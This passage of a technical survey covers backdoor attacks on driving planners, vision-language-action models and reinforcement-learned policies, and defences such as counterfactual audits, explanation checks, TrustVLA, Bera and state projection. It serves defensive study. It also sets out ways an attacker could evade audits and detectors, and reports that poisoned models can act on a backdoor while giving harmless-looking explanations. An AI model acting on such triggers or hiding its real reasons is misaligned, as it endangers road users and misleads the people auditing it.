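CADET flagged 1.63 objects per frame in a planner that nobody had attacked. It scores each object's influence relative to the largest influence in the frame, so at least one object always scores 1, even if removing it moves the path by no more than a few centimetres. An auditor looking for a backdoor should therefore also check how far the path moves in metres.

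Masking the flagged objects had little effect on the open-loop measures:

| SparseDrive | Path error | Collision rate | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.89 m | 0.00% | 0.887 |
| Masking by influence alone | 0.99 m | 0.16% | 0.881 |
| Masking by CADET | 0.96 m | 0.08% | 0.896 |

Guo and colleagues argue that path error can't show whether a planner relies on the right objects. If so, a small change in path error can't show that masking is safe either. Showing that masking is safe would take a closed-loop test, which they leave to future work.

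### A stability score that improves automatically

The stability score in the last column is 1 minus the average change in the plan when the tester alters objects with a plausibility near zero. CADET masks objects partly because their plausibility is low, so the tester alters many of the same objects that CADET masks. Altering a masked object can't affect the plan, so the score tends to rise whether or not the masking was right.

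On the mock planners, a rule that masked every implausible object scored a perfect 1.00 each time by hiding 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had never relied on. The score would also improve if the plausibility formula were wrong. If CADET masked the pedestrian at the kerb, the planner would no longer react to that pedestrian, and the test would count this as a success.

Guo and colleagues deal with this by inserting new objects into the generated scenes and rerunning the whole audit, so CADET has to find each one. It flagged 80% of them, and stability on the standard mock planner rose from 0.82 to 0.97. They had no such test for the nuScenes frames, and they describe the SparseDrive result, an improvement of only 0.009, as an upper bound.

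### Removing objects from the picture

Vision-language-action models usually have no list of objects to edit, so in *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased objects from the camera image. Their method is called Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. They detected and outlined the objects in 210 nuScenes frames, then had an image generator replace each one in turn with a realistic background, which produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. The model might have reacted to a simpler edit, such as a black rectangle, rather than to the object's absence.

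They tested Alpamayo 1, an open driving model from NVIDIA. It produces several random paths for each image, so they averaged the paths and measured how far the average moved:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{original}} \rVert$$

where $\bar{p}_t$ is the average position at time step $t$. Some results were sensible. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. Others were strange. In one scene, the most influential object was something the detector had labelled a tennis racket, and in another, a pedestrian who had already crossed mattered more than one stepping into the car's path.

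The strange cases may partly be noise. Panda and colleagues ran the model three times with different random seeds, and only about 6% of objects kept the same rank within their scene. About 40% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there. The model also received only a single still image from the front camera, with its other cameras blanked. Larger objects tended to have more influence, perhaps because they matter more or because erasing them repaints more of the picture. Repainting equally large patches of empty road would help separate the two explanations.

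An audit therefore needs to know how much the plan changes when nothing important has changed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured this for PlanT 2.0, a planner that works from a list of objects. Merely reordering the list can alter its plan. They set a noise floor at the 99th percentile of these changes, which was 2.0 m/s for the planned speed and 1.5 metres for the path. In their audit, an object counts as relevant only if removing it exceeds one of these limits:

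$$R_i = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_i}{2.0},\; \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_i}{1.5}\right) > 1$$

$\Delta v_i$ is the change in planned speed and $\mathrm{ADE}_i$ is the average distance between the two paths. A triggered slowdown of 5 km/h would fall below this floor, but a triggered emergency stop from normal speed would be far above it.

Removal tests need an extra planning run for every object. Reading the network's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each input, takes less computation. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared the two methods in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, attention identified that object 98% of the time. In scenes with two relevant objects, it identified only about 48% of them. Even at the strictest setting, typically at least half of the objects identified had no real effect on the plan. Attention was mostly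 concentrated on the vehicle directly ahead, so it would be a poor way to find a trigger at the roadside.

### When two objects act together

Removing one object at a time can also miss real causes. In *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) describe a car waiting to turn left while two other cars approach. If the auditor removes only one of them, the car still has to wait for the other, so neither appears to matter. They solve this by starting with an empty road and adding one object at a time.

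Adding objects has the opposite weakness. A trigger may need two cars to overtake at once, in which case adding either car alone has no effect.

| Situation | Remove one car | Add one car to an empty road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either car is enough to make the planner wait | No change | Planner waits |
| Both cars are needed to make the planner swerve | Swerve stops | No change |

An auditor who ran both tests would detect both situations. An attacker could still evade the removal test by using two stickers, either of which would set off the backdoor alone. Adding one of them to a clean scene would reveal the backdoor, but only if the auditor knew to try that sticker.

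### Reading the explanation instead

Many vision-language-action models write a short explanation before they plan, such as "stopping for a pedestrian." Reading these explanations would be much easier than removing objects one by one, but it works only if they reflect what determined the path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) point out that a model's written reasoning can improve its driving without reflecting how it decides.

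Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the explanations of four models while leaving the images unchanged. A model might react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

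where $d$ is the average distance between the new path and the original one. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. They tested AutoVLA and ORION on scenes from nuScenes, and the two Alpamayo models on NVIDIA's own recordings.

| Model | Explanation deleted | Stated decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
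| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of an explanation mattered more than its content. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the content, but the strongest edit to the explanation moved its path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. That is still not negligible, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change.

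*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in the CARLA simulator. One of ORION's own explanations made it plan to travel 0.44 metres less over three seconds. The same words shuffled into nonsense had almost the same effect, and the single word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect. Yet ORION's explanations matched its actions better overall than those of the other models tested, so a good match doesn't show that the explanation caused the action. By contrast, Alpamayo 1.5 travelled 20 metres less in six seconds when the researchers inserted a false statement about a car ahead on an empty road. They consider this an upper bound, because the model had not been trained on simulated images and may have relied on them less than usual.

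Chembu and colleagues found the opposite for Alpamayo 1.5, where contradictory explanations did not change the planned path. But they tried this on only one scene, so the other two experiments, which suggest that the model's explanations have some effect, are stronger evidence.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path matched its stated direction. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of the 202 nuScenes scenes in which it stated a direction, but Alpamayo 1.5's did in only 71 of 155. They judged direction by the side on which the path ended, which may exaggerate the mismatch, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) instead compared paths with the lanes on a map, and found that this made their automatic checks more accurate. They also labelled 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations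 by hand and judged a third unreliable, mostly because they described something the images didn't support. The path was consistent with 74 of the 100 reliable explanations.

These results concern models without a known backdoor, and an attacker would make explanations even less trustworthy. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that poisoned language models can act on a backdoor while writing reasoning that looks harmless. Someone who labels driving data could pair the attacker's action with an ordinary explanation, such as "slowing for traffic ahead". An explanation that mentioned an odd roadside object would be a useful clue, but an ordinary explanation wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

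A mismatch between the explanation and the path is a better warning sign. When the explanation was reliable, 27% of the paths inconsistent with it were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones. But if a quarter of ordinary plans are inconsistent, as in this sample, a rare plan triggered by a backdoor would be hard to pick out.

Manalu and colleagues combined the two approaches by erasing the objects that the models named in their explanations. The new explanations no longer mentioned the erased objects, but the path didn't always follow the new explanation. This is a good test of whether a model uses the evidence it cites, but a poor way to search for triggers, because it never removes an object that the explanation leaves out.

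### What an audit would catch

None of these experiments involved a planted backdoor in a driving model, so the following is inferred from how the audits work. CADET should catch an irrelevant roadside trigger if it appears in an audited scene and the planner lists it as an object, because its influence would be close to 1 and its plausibility close to 0. Image editing should also expose the trigger if its effect is large. In Panda and colleagues' tests, removing a fire hydrant never moved the path by more than about 2 metres, so a roadside object that moved it by 5 metres would stand out.

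A clean test set won't contain the trigger, so an auditor who has the training recordings should audit those. If 1% of the training frames are poisoned, a random sample of 81 frames, the number used in the SparseDrive audit, has a 44% chance of containing no trigger ($0.99^{81} \approx 0.44$). A sample of 500 would almost certainly contain one. Auditing that many is practical, since the SparseDrive audit took only minutes on one graphics card. An auditor without the training data has to insert guessed triggers into clean scenes.

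The planner also has to list the trigger as an object, because CADET can't remove anything that isn't on the list. A detector trained on the standard nuScenes categories detects ten kinds of object, including cars, pedestrians and traffic cones, but not balloons or mailboxes. If the attacker puts a sticker on the car ahead, removing the car also removes the sticker, but the gate protects the car. An image editor could erase the sticker alone if someone thought to select it. Even when CADET masks the right entry, the network has already processed the images, so the trigger could still affect the plan through other entries.

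A trigger near the lane is harder to flag. If it works equally well in all conditions, its dispersion is close to zero and its score can't exceed $1 - \rho_i$. Any such trigger with a plausibility of 0.5 or more will pass, however strongly the planner reacts to it, and a traffic cone at the edge of the lane might be plausible enough.

CADET would almost certainly miss a trigger made of nearby traffic. Two cars overtaking at once would both have high influence, but the gate protects them because they are close and moving, and an auditor would expect a planner to react to them anyway. To catch this backdoor, the audit would have to check whether the reaction makes sense as well as how large it is. A planner that reacts properly should keep its distance from an overtaking car, but a poisoned one might plan a path closer to one of the cars than it would have on an empty road.

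## Detecting and erasing visual triggers while the policy runs

An audit covers only the scenes that someone thought to test. A defence that runs in the car can examine the scene that contains the trigger, even if no auditor tested it, but it has only a fraction of a second to detect the problem and respond. Several recent defences remove the trigger from the camera image before the policy acts on it. They don't change the policy's weights, so a developer can use them on a frozen policy if they can read the policy's internal values.

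Researchers have tested these defences on robot arms, but apparently no one had published a test on a driving model as of December 2026. The robots use vision-language-action models, as the newest driving policies do, so the methods could also work for driving, but their success rates may differ.

### The attack behind most of the results

*TrustVLA*, the most thoroughly tested of these defences, was designed to counter an attack from *BadVLA* (2025). The attacker first trains the part of the robot's model that processes images, so that adding the trigger to an image changes that part's output as much as possible. In one test, the cosine similarity between the outputs with and without the trigger, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. The rest never learns what to do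 with a triggered image, so when the trigger appears, the arm drifts off course and fails its task.

The attacker doesn't choose a particular wrong action, such as a sharp left turn. The attack should be easier than most to detect from inside the model, because it is designed to push triggered images away from clean ones.

Simple image cleaning does not stop it. The tests in *BadVLA* used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Adding strong noise to the images seemed to lower the attack success rate from 98.8% to 94.1%, but the definition of attack success explains the whole improvement:

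$$\text{ASR} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{triggered success}}{\text{baseline triggered success}}\right) \times \frac{\text{clean success}}{\text{baseline clean success}}$$

The rate is measured relative to a model without the backdoor and capped at 100%. Because of the second factor, it falls whenever the defence makes the robot worse at its ordinary work. The reported figures are consistent with the robot never succeeding when the trigger is present, at any level of noise or of JPEG compression, which discards fine image detail. The strongest noise lowered clean success from 95.8% to 91.3% without stopping the trigger from working. Further training on other tasks also failed to stop it.

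### How TrustVLA finds the trigger

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, look for signs of the trigger inside the model. Their main test model, OpenVLA, divides the camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a token, which every layer of the network updates. At each layer, TrustVLA passes the token through the model's final output step, which gives a score to every entry in the model's vocabulary. Adding up the exponentials of those scores gives the token's total evidence $E$. With $V$ entries in the vocabulary, the token's uncertainty is

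$$\text{EU} = \frac{V}{E + 2V}$$

In ordinary scenes, the uncertainty varies from patch to patch. A trigger raises the evidence across the image, which brings the patches' uncertainties closer together. For example, if $V$ is 100 and two patches have evidence of 100 and 300, their uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies both amounts of evidence by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05.

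TrustVLA summarises each image with five statistics $q_k$: the average and lowest uncertainty, the highest evidence, the evidence in the late layers, and how much the uncertainty varies across the image in the first layer. The anomaly score adds them up after comparing each with its normal value on clean runs:

$$R(X) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \eta_k \, \frac{q_k - c_k}{s_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is the normal value, $s_k$ is the normal spread, and $\eta_k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a higher result is always more suspicious. An image is suspicious if $R(X)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The defender sets $\tau$ slightly above nearly all the scores from clean runs, which requires no triggered examples.

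For a suspicious image, TrustVLA then looks for the trigger. It starts from the patches whose share of the network's attention is unusually high in the late layers compared with all layers. Around these it forms candidate regions $S$ of at most 16 patches, about 6% of the image. It masks each region in turn and recalculates the score. A region counts as the likely trigger only if

$$R(M_S(X)) \leq \tau, \qquad |S| \leq 16$$

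where $M_S(X)$ is the image with that region masked. This is a counterfactual test like those in the audits, except that it measures the change in an internal score instead of the change in the planned path.

If several regions pass, TrustVLA picks one that lowers the score a lot relative to its size. It then fills the region with plausible background (inpainting), and the policy acts on the repaired image. If no region passes, the system enters a fail-safe mode, which for a robot arm means stopping.

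The masking test matters because attention alone is a poor guide to what should be erased. In a separate set of triggered runs, erasing the regions selected by attention alone gave a success rate of 74%, compared with 88% for the full method. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also found attention to be a poor guide when they used it to audit a driving planner.

### Results on robot arms

Fu and colleagues tested their defence against BadVLA and against INFUSE, an attack designed to survive later training on clean data. For each attack they ran 2,000 simulated episodes with the trigger and 2,000 without, split evenly across four groups of LIBERO tasks. The table shows averages across the four groups.

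| Defence | BadVLA: clean success | BadVLA: triggered success | INFUSE: clean success | INFUSE: triggered success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 96% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Added noise | 94% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| Weight auditing | 96% | 0% | 94% | 39% |
| TrustVLA | 97% | 90% | 96% | 94% |

Weight auditing compares the suspect model with its clean original and resets the 20% of modules that changed most. It did not help against BadVLA. Against INFUSE, triggered success ranged from 1% to 77% across task groups. The method also requires the clean original, which a developer who downloaded only the poisoned model may not have.

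Against the BadVLA attack, TrustVLA's success rate ranged from 84.0% to 97.6% in triggered episodes and from 92.8% to 99.0% in clean ones. It raised no false alarms in the 2,000 clean episodes and missed the trigger in only 11 of the 2,000 triggered ones. Most of the remaining failures came after detection. Giving the system the trigger's exact location raised its average success in triggered episodes from 90.2% to 96.1%, so much of the loss came from erasing the wrong region or only part of the right one. In a smaller test on the hardest group of tasks, the failures were concentrated in two tasks with cluttered scenes, such as putting a book into a compartment of a desk organiser, and streets are usually more cluttered than these scenes.

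The absence of false alarms is also less reassuring for a car than for a robot arm, because the clean runs used to set the threshold came from the same simulator as the test. In a separate check on stored samples, a threshold set from five clean examples gave false alarms on 17% of the clean samples, and using 40 examples reduced this to 2.5%. A threshold for driving would have to allow for rain, darkness, tunnels and roadworks, each of which widens the range of normal scores and makes a trigger easier to miss.

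The defence worked less consistently on a second model, $\pi_{0.5}$, which produces its actions differently. Fu and colleagues define the remaining attack success as the relative drop in success rate from undefended runs without the trigger to defended runs with it. This drop ranged from 0.4% to 24.1% across the four groups of tasks. In the worst group, 60.6% of the defended runs with the trigger succeeded, compared with 79.8% of the undefended runs without it.

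They also tried $\pi_{0.5}$ on a physical arm, with a purple wooden block as the trigger and 30 runs in each condition:

| Task | Clean policy | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Trigger, TrustVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 26 | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| Place and stack blocks | 30 | 28 | 1 | 24 |

On the strawberry task, the defence restored nearly all the performance lost to the trigger, but poisoning had already made the policy much worse without a trigger, which a developer would probably have noticed. The simulated and physical results for $\pi_{0.5}$ don't include the defended policy's success without the trigger, so the defence's effect on this model's normal performance is unknown.

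### The delay

Each call to OpenVLA took a little over 100 milliseconds. TrustVLA's monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds on clean runs and an average of 16 to 50 milliseconds on triggered runs.

Those averages understate how long a search for the trigger takes, because the search ran on only 3 to 8% of the calls in triggered runs. If the monitoring takes equally long with and without a trigger, each search must have taken about 0.4 seconds. A robot arm can pause for that long, but a car at 50 km/h travels between 5 and 6 metres in that time. The car would have to keep following its previous plan during the search, and if the trigger came into view gradually, it might already have altered that plan. A driving policy with six cameras would also have more images to search.

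### Bera: rebuilding unusual parts of the image

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, present a similar defence called Bera. Where TrustVLA first decides whether the whole image is suspicious, Bera examines each token separately. The defender collects final-layer tokens from successful clean runs and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they normally vary. The distance of a new token $b_j$ from normal is

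$$s_j = (b_j - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (b_j - \mu)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean tokens vary little. A token is suspicious if its distance exceeds a threshold.

The second test uses attention. Li and colleagues found that clean and triggered images produce similar attention patterns in the early layers, but in later layers the trigger draws attention away from the object the robot should handle. For each later layer, Bera sorts the tokens into six clusters and keeps the one that receives the most attention. The researchers chose six to match the number of joints in the arm, although clusters of image tokens have no obvious connection with joints.

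Bera erases only the tokens that fail both tests. A decoder trained on clean images to fill in missing patches rebuilds those parts of the picture from their surroundings, and the policy acts on the result. The decoder also receives a summary of the whole original image, including the trigger, which might let traces of the trigger back in.

The tests used real robots, with 30% of the training data poisoned and a checkerboard covering 10% of the camera's view as the trigger. The attacker wanted the robot to make a specific dangerous movement, such as hitting a teddy bear or the table, and the attack success rate is how often it did. The results table gives averages over four tasks with 30 trials each. DeDe, an earlier method, masks random parts of the image and rebuilds them.

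| Model | Defence | Clean success | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | None | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| OpenVLA | DeDe | 76.7% | 49.2% |
| OpenVLA | Bera | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| DexGraspVLA | None | 87.5% | 93.3% |
| DexGraspVLA | DeDe | 80.8% | 39.2% |
| DexGraspVLA | Bera | 85.8% | 8.3% |

Across both models, policies defended by Bera had five fewer successes in 240 clean trials than undefended ones, a difference that could be due to chance. On DexGraspVLA, the robot completed its task in 74% of the triggered trials. In about 18%, it neither made the attacker's movement nor completed its task. That is harmless when a robot fails to pick up a can, but it could cause harm if a car fails to follow its lane.

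When the researchers blanked the suspicious tokens instead of rebuilding them, the average of clean success and attack resistance fell from 87.5 to 68.3. The defence was also weaker against a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene, than against the checkerboard or a circular block. Most objects an attacker could leave beside a road would also look natural there.

Bera passes the rebuilt image to the policy without checking whether the trigger is gone. TrustVLA, by contrast, recalculates the anomaly score after masking a region and stops the robot if no mask lowers it.

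### Attacks that leave a fainter trace

*TMT* (2026), the most recent of these defences, shows how much the results depend on the attack. It trains two networks on clean runs of the robot. One learns which image and text tokens are normal given those from the moment before, and the other learns how each layer normally changes the tokens. The detector raises an alarm when either the tokens or the changes differ too much from what the networks learned. *TMT* trains the detector on three LIBERO tasks and tests it on tasks it has never encountered, which is closer to driving on an unfamiliar road.

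| Attack | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs with a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadVLA: white patch, task fails | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA: a box in the scene, robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA: a red dot and the word "carefully", gripper opens | 73.6% | 0% |

These rates matched or beat those of ten other detectors, including TrustVLA. The detector still missed about a quarter of the DropVLA runs, and under GoBA it raised a false alarm in one in twelve clean runs. Both attacks are closer to what an attacker would want from a car than BadVLA is. Opening a gripper is normal for a robot, just as braking is for a car, and only the timing is wrong. TrustVLA's high detection rates against BadVLA may therefore overstate how well it would detect a poisoned driving policy.

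The second network is also limited because it monitors a single step between layers, which the system chooses only after the first network has flagged a triggered run and further checks have confirmed it. That is acceptable for a laboratory robot, but a car might encounter its first trigger on a motorway, before the system has chosen which step to monitor.

### Triggers in driving models

Research on poisoned vision-language driving models has concentrated on attacks, and the few defences studied are simple. In 2024, *Physical Backdoor Attack Can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* used everyday objects, such as balloons, footballs and traffic cones, to make a model recommend sudden braking or acceleration. The model only gives advice in words, and a separate planner would carry it out.

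The researchers tried one defence, further training on clean images. Without it, a football triggered the attacker's advice in 65 to 71% of test images. Training on 3,000 clean images from a car's rear camera reduced this almost to zero. Smaller sets were less effective. They argue that this defence is impractical for a company that buys a model, because it takes about as much effort as tuning a clean one. They reported only the attack success rate, so the effect on the model's ordinary advice is unknown. They also tried only one trigger object. The same kind of training did not remove BadVLA from a robot's model.

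Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, triggered a backdoor with a faint reflection of an object, such as a bicycle, laid over the front camera image. The reflection makes the model begin its answer with a long, irrelevant passage, which delays the useful part. The trigger worked at most 46% of the time with 10% of the training images poisoned, and up to 71% with 20% poisoned.

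They tested no defences but suggested three, including removing reflections from the images, which would not require finding a compact region. They also suggested monitoring the answers for unusual length or strange opening words and switching to a backup system. This should take little computation and work well against this particular attack, since the harm comes from the length of the answer. Cutting answers off at a fixed length would not be enough, because the irrelevant passage comes first and the driving advice would be lost.

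Their third suggestion is to add reflections to more training images while leaving the normal answers in place. If 10% of the images have a reflection and a long answer, and the developer adds reflections to another 30%, only a quarter of the images with reflections have a long answer. This directly weakens the spurious correlation, but the developer must control the training and guess that the trigger is a reflection.

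*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* uses a trigger that combines graffiti on a wall with a question in another language, for example Chinese instead of English. The attack succeeded on all triggered questions when 10% of the data was poisoned. For the larger of two models, the success rate averaged 90% across three poisoning rates. Some measures of answer quality improved on clean questions. At the 10% rate, the larger model's BLEU-1 score, which counts words shared with a reference answer, rose from 57.1 to 64.7, though two other measures fell slightly. A developer who looked only for a drop in quality could easily miss the backdoor.

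The researchers tested no defence, and it is unclear whether erasing the graffiti would help. If the backdoor needs both signals, removing either one should disable it. But when the researchers trained separate models with only one kind of trigger, graffiti alone worked 12% of the time on the larger model and the change of language alone worked 95%. The model trained on both may therefore have learned mainly the change of language, but the published results don't show how it responds to each signal separately. Translating every question into one language before it reaches the model would be a simple way to remove the text trigger, whether or not the graffiti was erased.

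In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose detecting visual triggers by rewording the question in controlled ways, rather than by searching for a region of the image. They found that when a trigger is present, a poisoned model's answers and confidence hardly change even if the question does, so their method checks for this unusual stability. It needs neither the model's weights nor clean reference data, so it could suit a developer whose driving unit is sealed but accepts text.

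Rong and colleagues tested the detector on general models that answer questions about images. In driving, the correct answer can also stay the same when the question changes. If a child runs into the road, the policy should brake whether it is told to turn left or continue straight. The detector would need to distinguish correct braking from braking caused by a trigger, and asking several versions of each question would add to the delay.

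### Where erasing a trigger would fail on the road

A trigger that spreads across the whole image, such as a reflection, has no compact region to erase. Fu and colleagues do not expect TrustVLA to repair such images; they expect it to detect the trigger and stop the robot instead. Stopping is usually safe for an arm bolted to a table, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, and an attacker who wanted the car to stop would have succeeded. A fail-safe for driving would need a second system that does not share the poisoned model and can at least bring the car to the roadside.

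Erasing a compact object can be worse than stopping. A region passes the acceptance test if hiding it returns the score to normal. Hiding a trigger does this, but so could hiding an overturned lorry, if the lorry is what made the scene unusual. TrustVLA would then paint empty road over the lorry and let the policy drive on. Its limit of 16 patches would not prevent this, because a region a quarter of the image wide and a quarter high fits within it. Bera has the same weakness, because it erases regions that both look unusual and attract attention, and an unexpected hazard is likely to do both.

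Erasing a trigger removes the backdoor's signal, but it may also remove information that the policy needs to drive safely. For example, the trigger could be a traffic cone that marks roadworks, or a football rolling into the street, which is a reason to slow down because a child may follow it.

Even when the policy doesn't need to see the trigger, erasing it may also hide something next to it. If a camera with a 70-degree field of view produces images 1,600 pixels wide and 900 high, each patch in a 16-by-16 grid covers 100 by 56 pixels. A pedestrian 30 metres away is about 65 pixels tall and 20 wide, so two patches, one above the other, could hide the whole person. If the trigger is a balloon held by a child, a defence working at this resolution would have to erase most of the child to remove the balloon. A finer grid would help, but the defence would have more regions to search.

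Triggers made of traffic are even harder to defend against. If two cars overtaking at once activate the backdoor, erasing the trigger means erasing at least one of the cars. TrustVLA might also miss the trigger, because it scores one moment at a time and the two cars may look ordinary in any single image. TMT also considers the previous moment, but that may not be enough for a manoeuvre that can last several seconds.

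Attackers can also adapt to the defence. Fu and colleagues trained two versions of BadVLA with a penalty for differences between the model's internal representations of triggered and clean images. TrustVLA still detected all 100 triggered runs, and after erasure the trigger reduced the success rate by at most 6.3% of its clean value. The test was small, covered one group of tasks, and varied only the training penalty, not the form of the trigger. An attacker could instead place two stickers far apart, either of which activates the backdoor. Hiding one would leave the other active, so the score would stay high and no small region would pass. The attacker could then force the fail-safe whenever they liked.

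A version for driving could use a plausibility score, like the one in Guo and colleagues' audit, to avoid erasing anything that might physically affect the car. This would keep the child and the lorry in the image, but it would also leave in any trigger on a vehicle or in the lane. Another safeguard would be to give the repaired image only to the planner, while a separate emergency-braking system continues to use the original camera images and the radar. The emergency system would then still brake for an erased lorry, even if the planner's route went through it.

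## Cleaning states and monitoring behaviour in reinforcement-learned policies

Erasing a trigger from a camera image works only if the trigger fills a compact region. For many policies trained by reinforcement learning, the input (the state) is a list of numbers, such as speeds and distances, rather than an image. One group of defences cleans the whole state before the policy receives it. Another monitors the policy's internal activity or its actions without changing the state. Neither group changes the policy's weights, and most of the evidence comes from video games.

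### Projecting each state onto the clean ones

Ordinary states usually fill only a small part of the space of possible states. For example, when one car follows another, their speeds are nearly always similar. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use this in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* to remove triggers that push the state outside that part.

The defender first runs the suspect policy where nobody can show it the trigger. For a downloaded driving policy, Bharti and colleagues suggest a few days of test drives in an enclosed facility. The defender records states from these runs and calculates their average $\mu$ and their covariance, which describes how the numbers vary together. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, $u_1, \dots, u_D$, are the directions in which the states vary, in order from most to least. The defender keeps the first $d$ of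 them, which span the "safe subspace". From then on, the defence replaces each new state $s$ with its projection

$$\hat{s} = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^{\top} (s - \mu)$$

and gives $\hat{s}$ to the unchanged policy.

In an invented example, the state has two numbers, the car's own speed and the speed of the car ahead, each in metres per second above or below its average. In the clean runs the two numbers are almost equal, so the defender keeps only the direction in which they rise and fall together. Projecting a state onto that direction replaces both numbers with their mean.

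| Trigger | True state | State with trigger | After projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the subspace: adds (3, −3) | (2, 2) | (5, −1) | (2, 2) |
| Inside the subspace: adds (3, 3) | (2, 2) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

The projection removes the first trigger completely and doesn't touch the second, because two cars both driving faster than average is an ordinary state.

Bharti and colleagues prove a guarantee for triggers that lie entirely outside the subspace. They also assume that a small change in the state causes only a small change in the policy's action probabilities, limited by a factor $L$. The policy's loss of reward is then at most

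$$V^{*} - \hat{V} \;\leq\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D} \lambda_i} \;+\; \epsilon$$

Here $V^{*}$ is the expected total reward of the best policy, and $\hat{V}$ is that of the cleaned policy while the attacker is using the trigger. Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean states along a discarded direction, and $\epsilon$ is the error from estimating the directions with a limited sample. The bound is loose for long tasks. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the total reward can't exceed 100. With $L = 1$, the discarded variance would have to be below 0.0001 for the bound to rule out losing all the reward.

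They tested the method on two Atari games. In Boxing, the state was 32 bytes of the console's memory, and the trigger changed a byte that is always zero in normal play. In Breakout, the state was 28,224 pixel values, and the trigger was a small square near the top left corner. With enough clean samples, the cleaned policy regained its normal score in both games even with the trigger present. Boxing needed about two dozen samples and Breakout tens of thousands.

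The published plots show the cleaned policy only under attack, so they don't show how much projection lowers the score without one. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this when evaluating their own defence in *BehaviorGuard* and found that projection cut the clean score in Breakout from 445 to 212. They may not have given the method enough data. In their timing test, it received 10 episodes of at most 2,000 steps each. Those 20,000 states can reveal at most 20,000 directions, which is roughly the number Bharti and colleagues had to keep.

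### Triggers that resemble ordinary states

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, defeated the projection with a single missing tile in Breakout, a game in which the player knocks tiles out of a wall. They chose as their trigger a gap that could plausibly appear but that the game's mechanics practically never produce. The gap remained in the picture after projection, and the policy kept failing however many clean samples they used. Changing the number of directions made little difference. The cleaning also took several days, longer than training the policy.

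Many triggers lie partly inside the subspace and partly outside. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured the outside part as a share of the trigger's total length:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \text{part of the trigger outside the subspace} \rVert}{\lVert \text{whole trigger} \rVert}$$

Their policy controls a mobile phone network, using eight measurements from each of the last 20 time steps. They planted backdoors with four known attacks. When they deleted the inside part of each trigger, projection recovered all the lost reward, as the theory predicts. A real attacker has no reason to delete it. When the triggers were free to alter the measurements that the policy relies on, the results were much worse:

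| Attack | Share outside the subspace ($\eta$) | Lost reward recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TrojDRL | 36% | 0% |
| Q-Incept | 45% | 0.1% |
| SleeperNets | 67% | 22% |
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |

Uddin and colleagues also flagged any state that was unusually far from its projection. This did little better than chance at detecting the three attacks that projection couldn't repair.

Replacing the projection with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress clean states and rebuild them, recovered 95 to 100% of the reward for all four attacks. This shows that a trigger inside a flat subspace can still be unusual in ways a more flexible model can detect. But the test was easy because the policy had only two actions and one was always harmful, so a policy that ignored the measurements and always chose the other would have scored perfectly. A driving policy needs the details of the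 state, and this experiment can't show whether the cleaning preserves them.

### Looking for unusual activations

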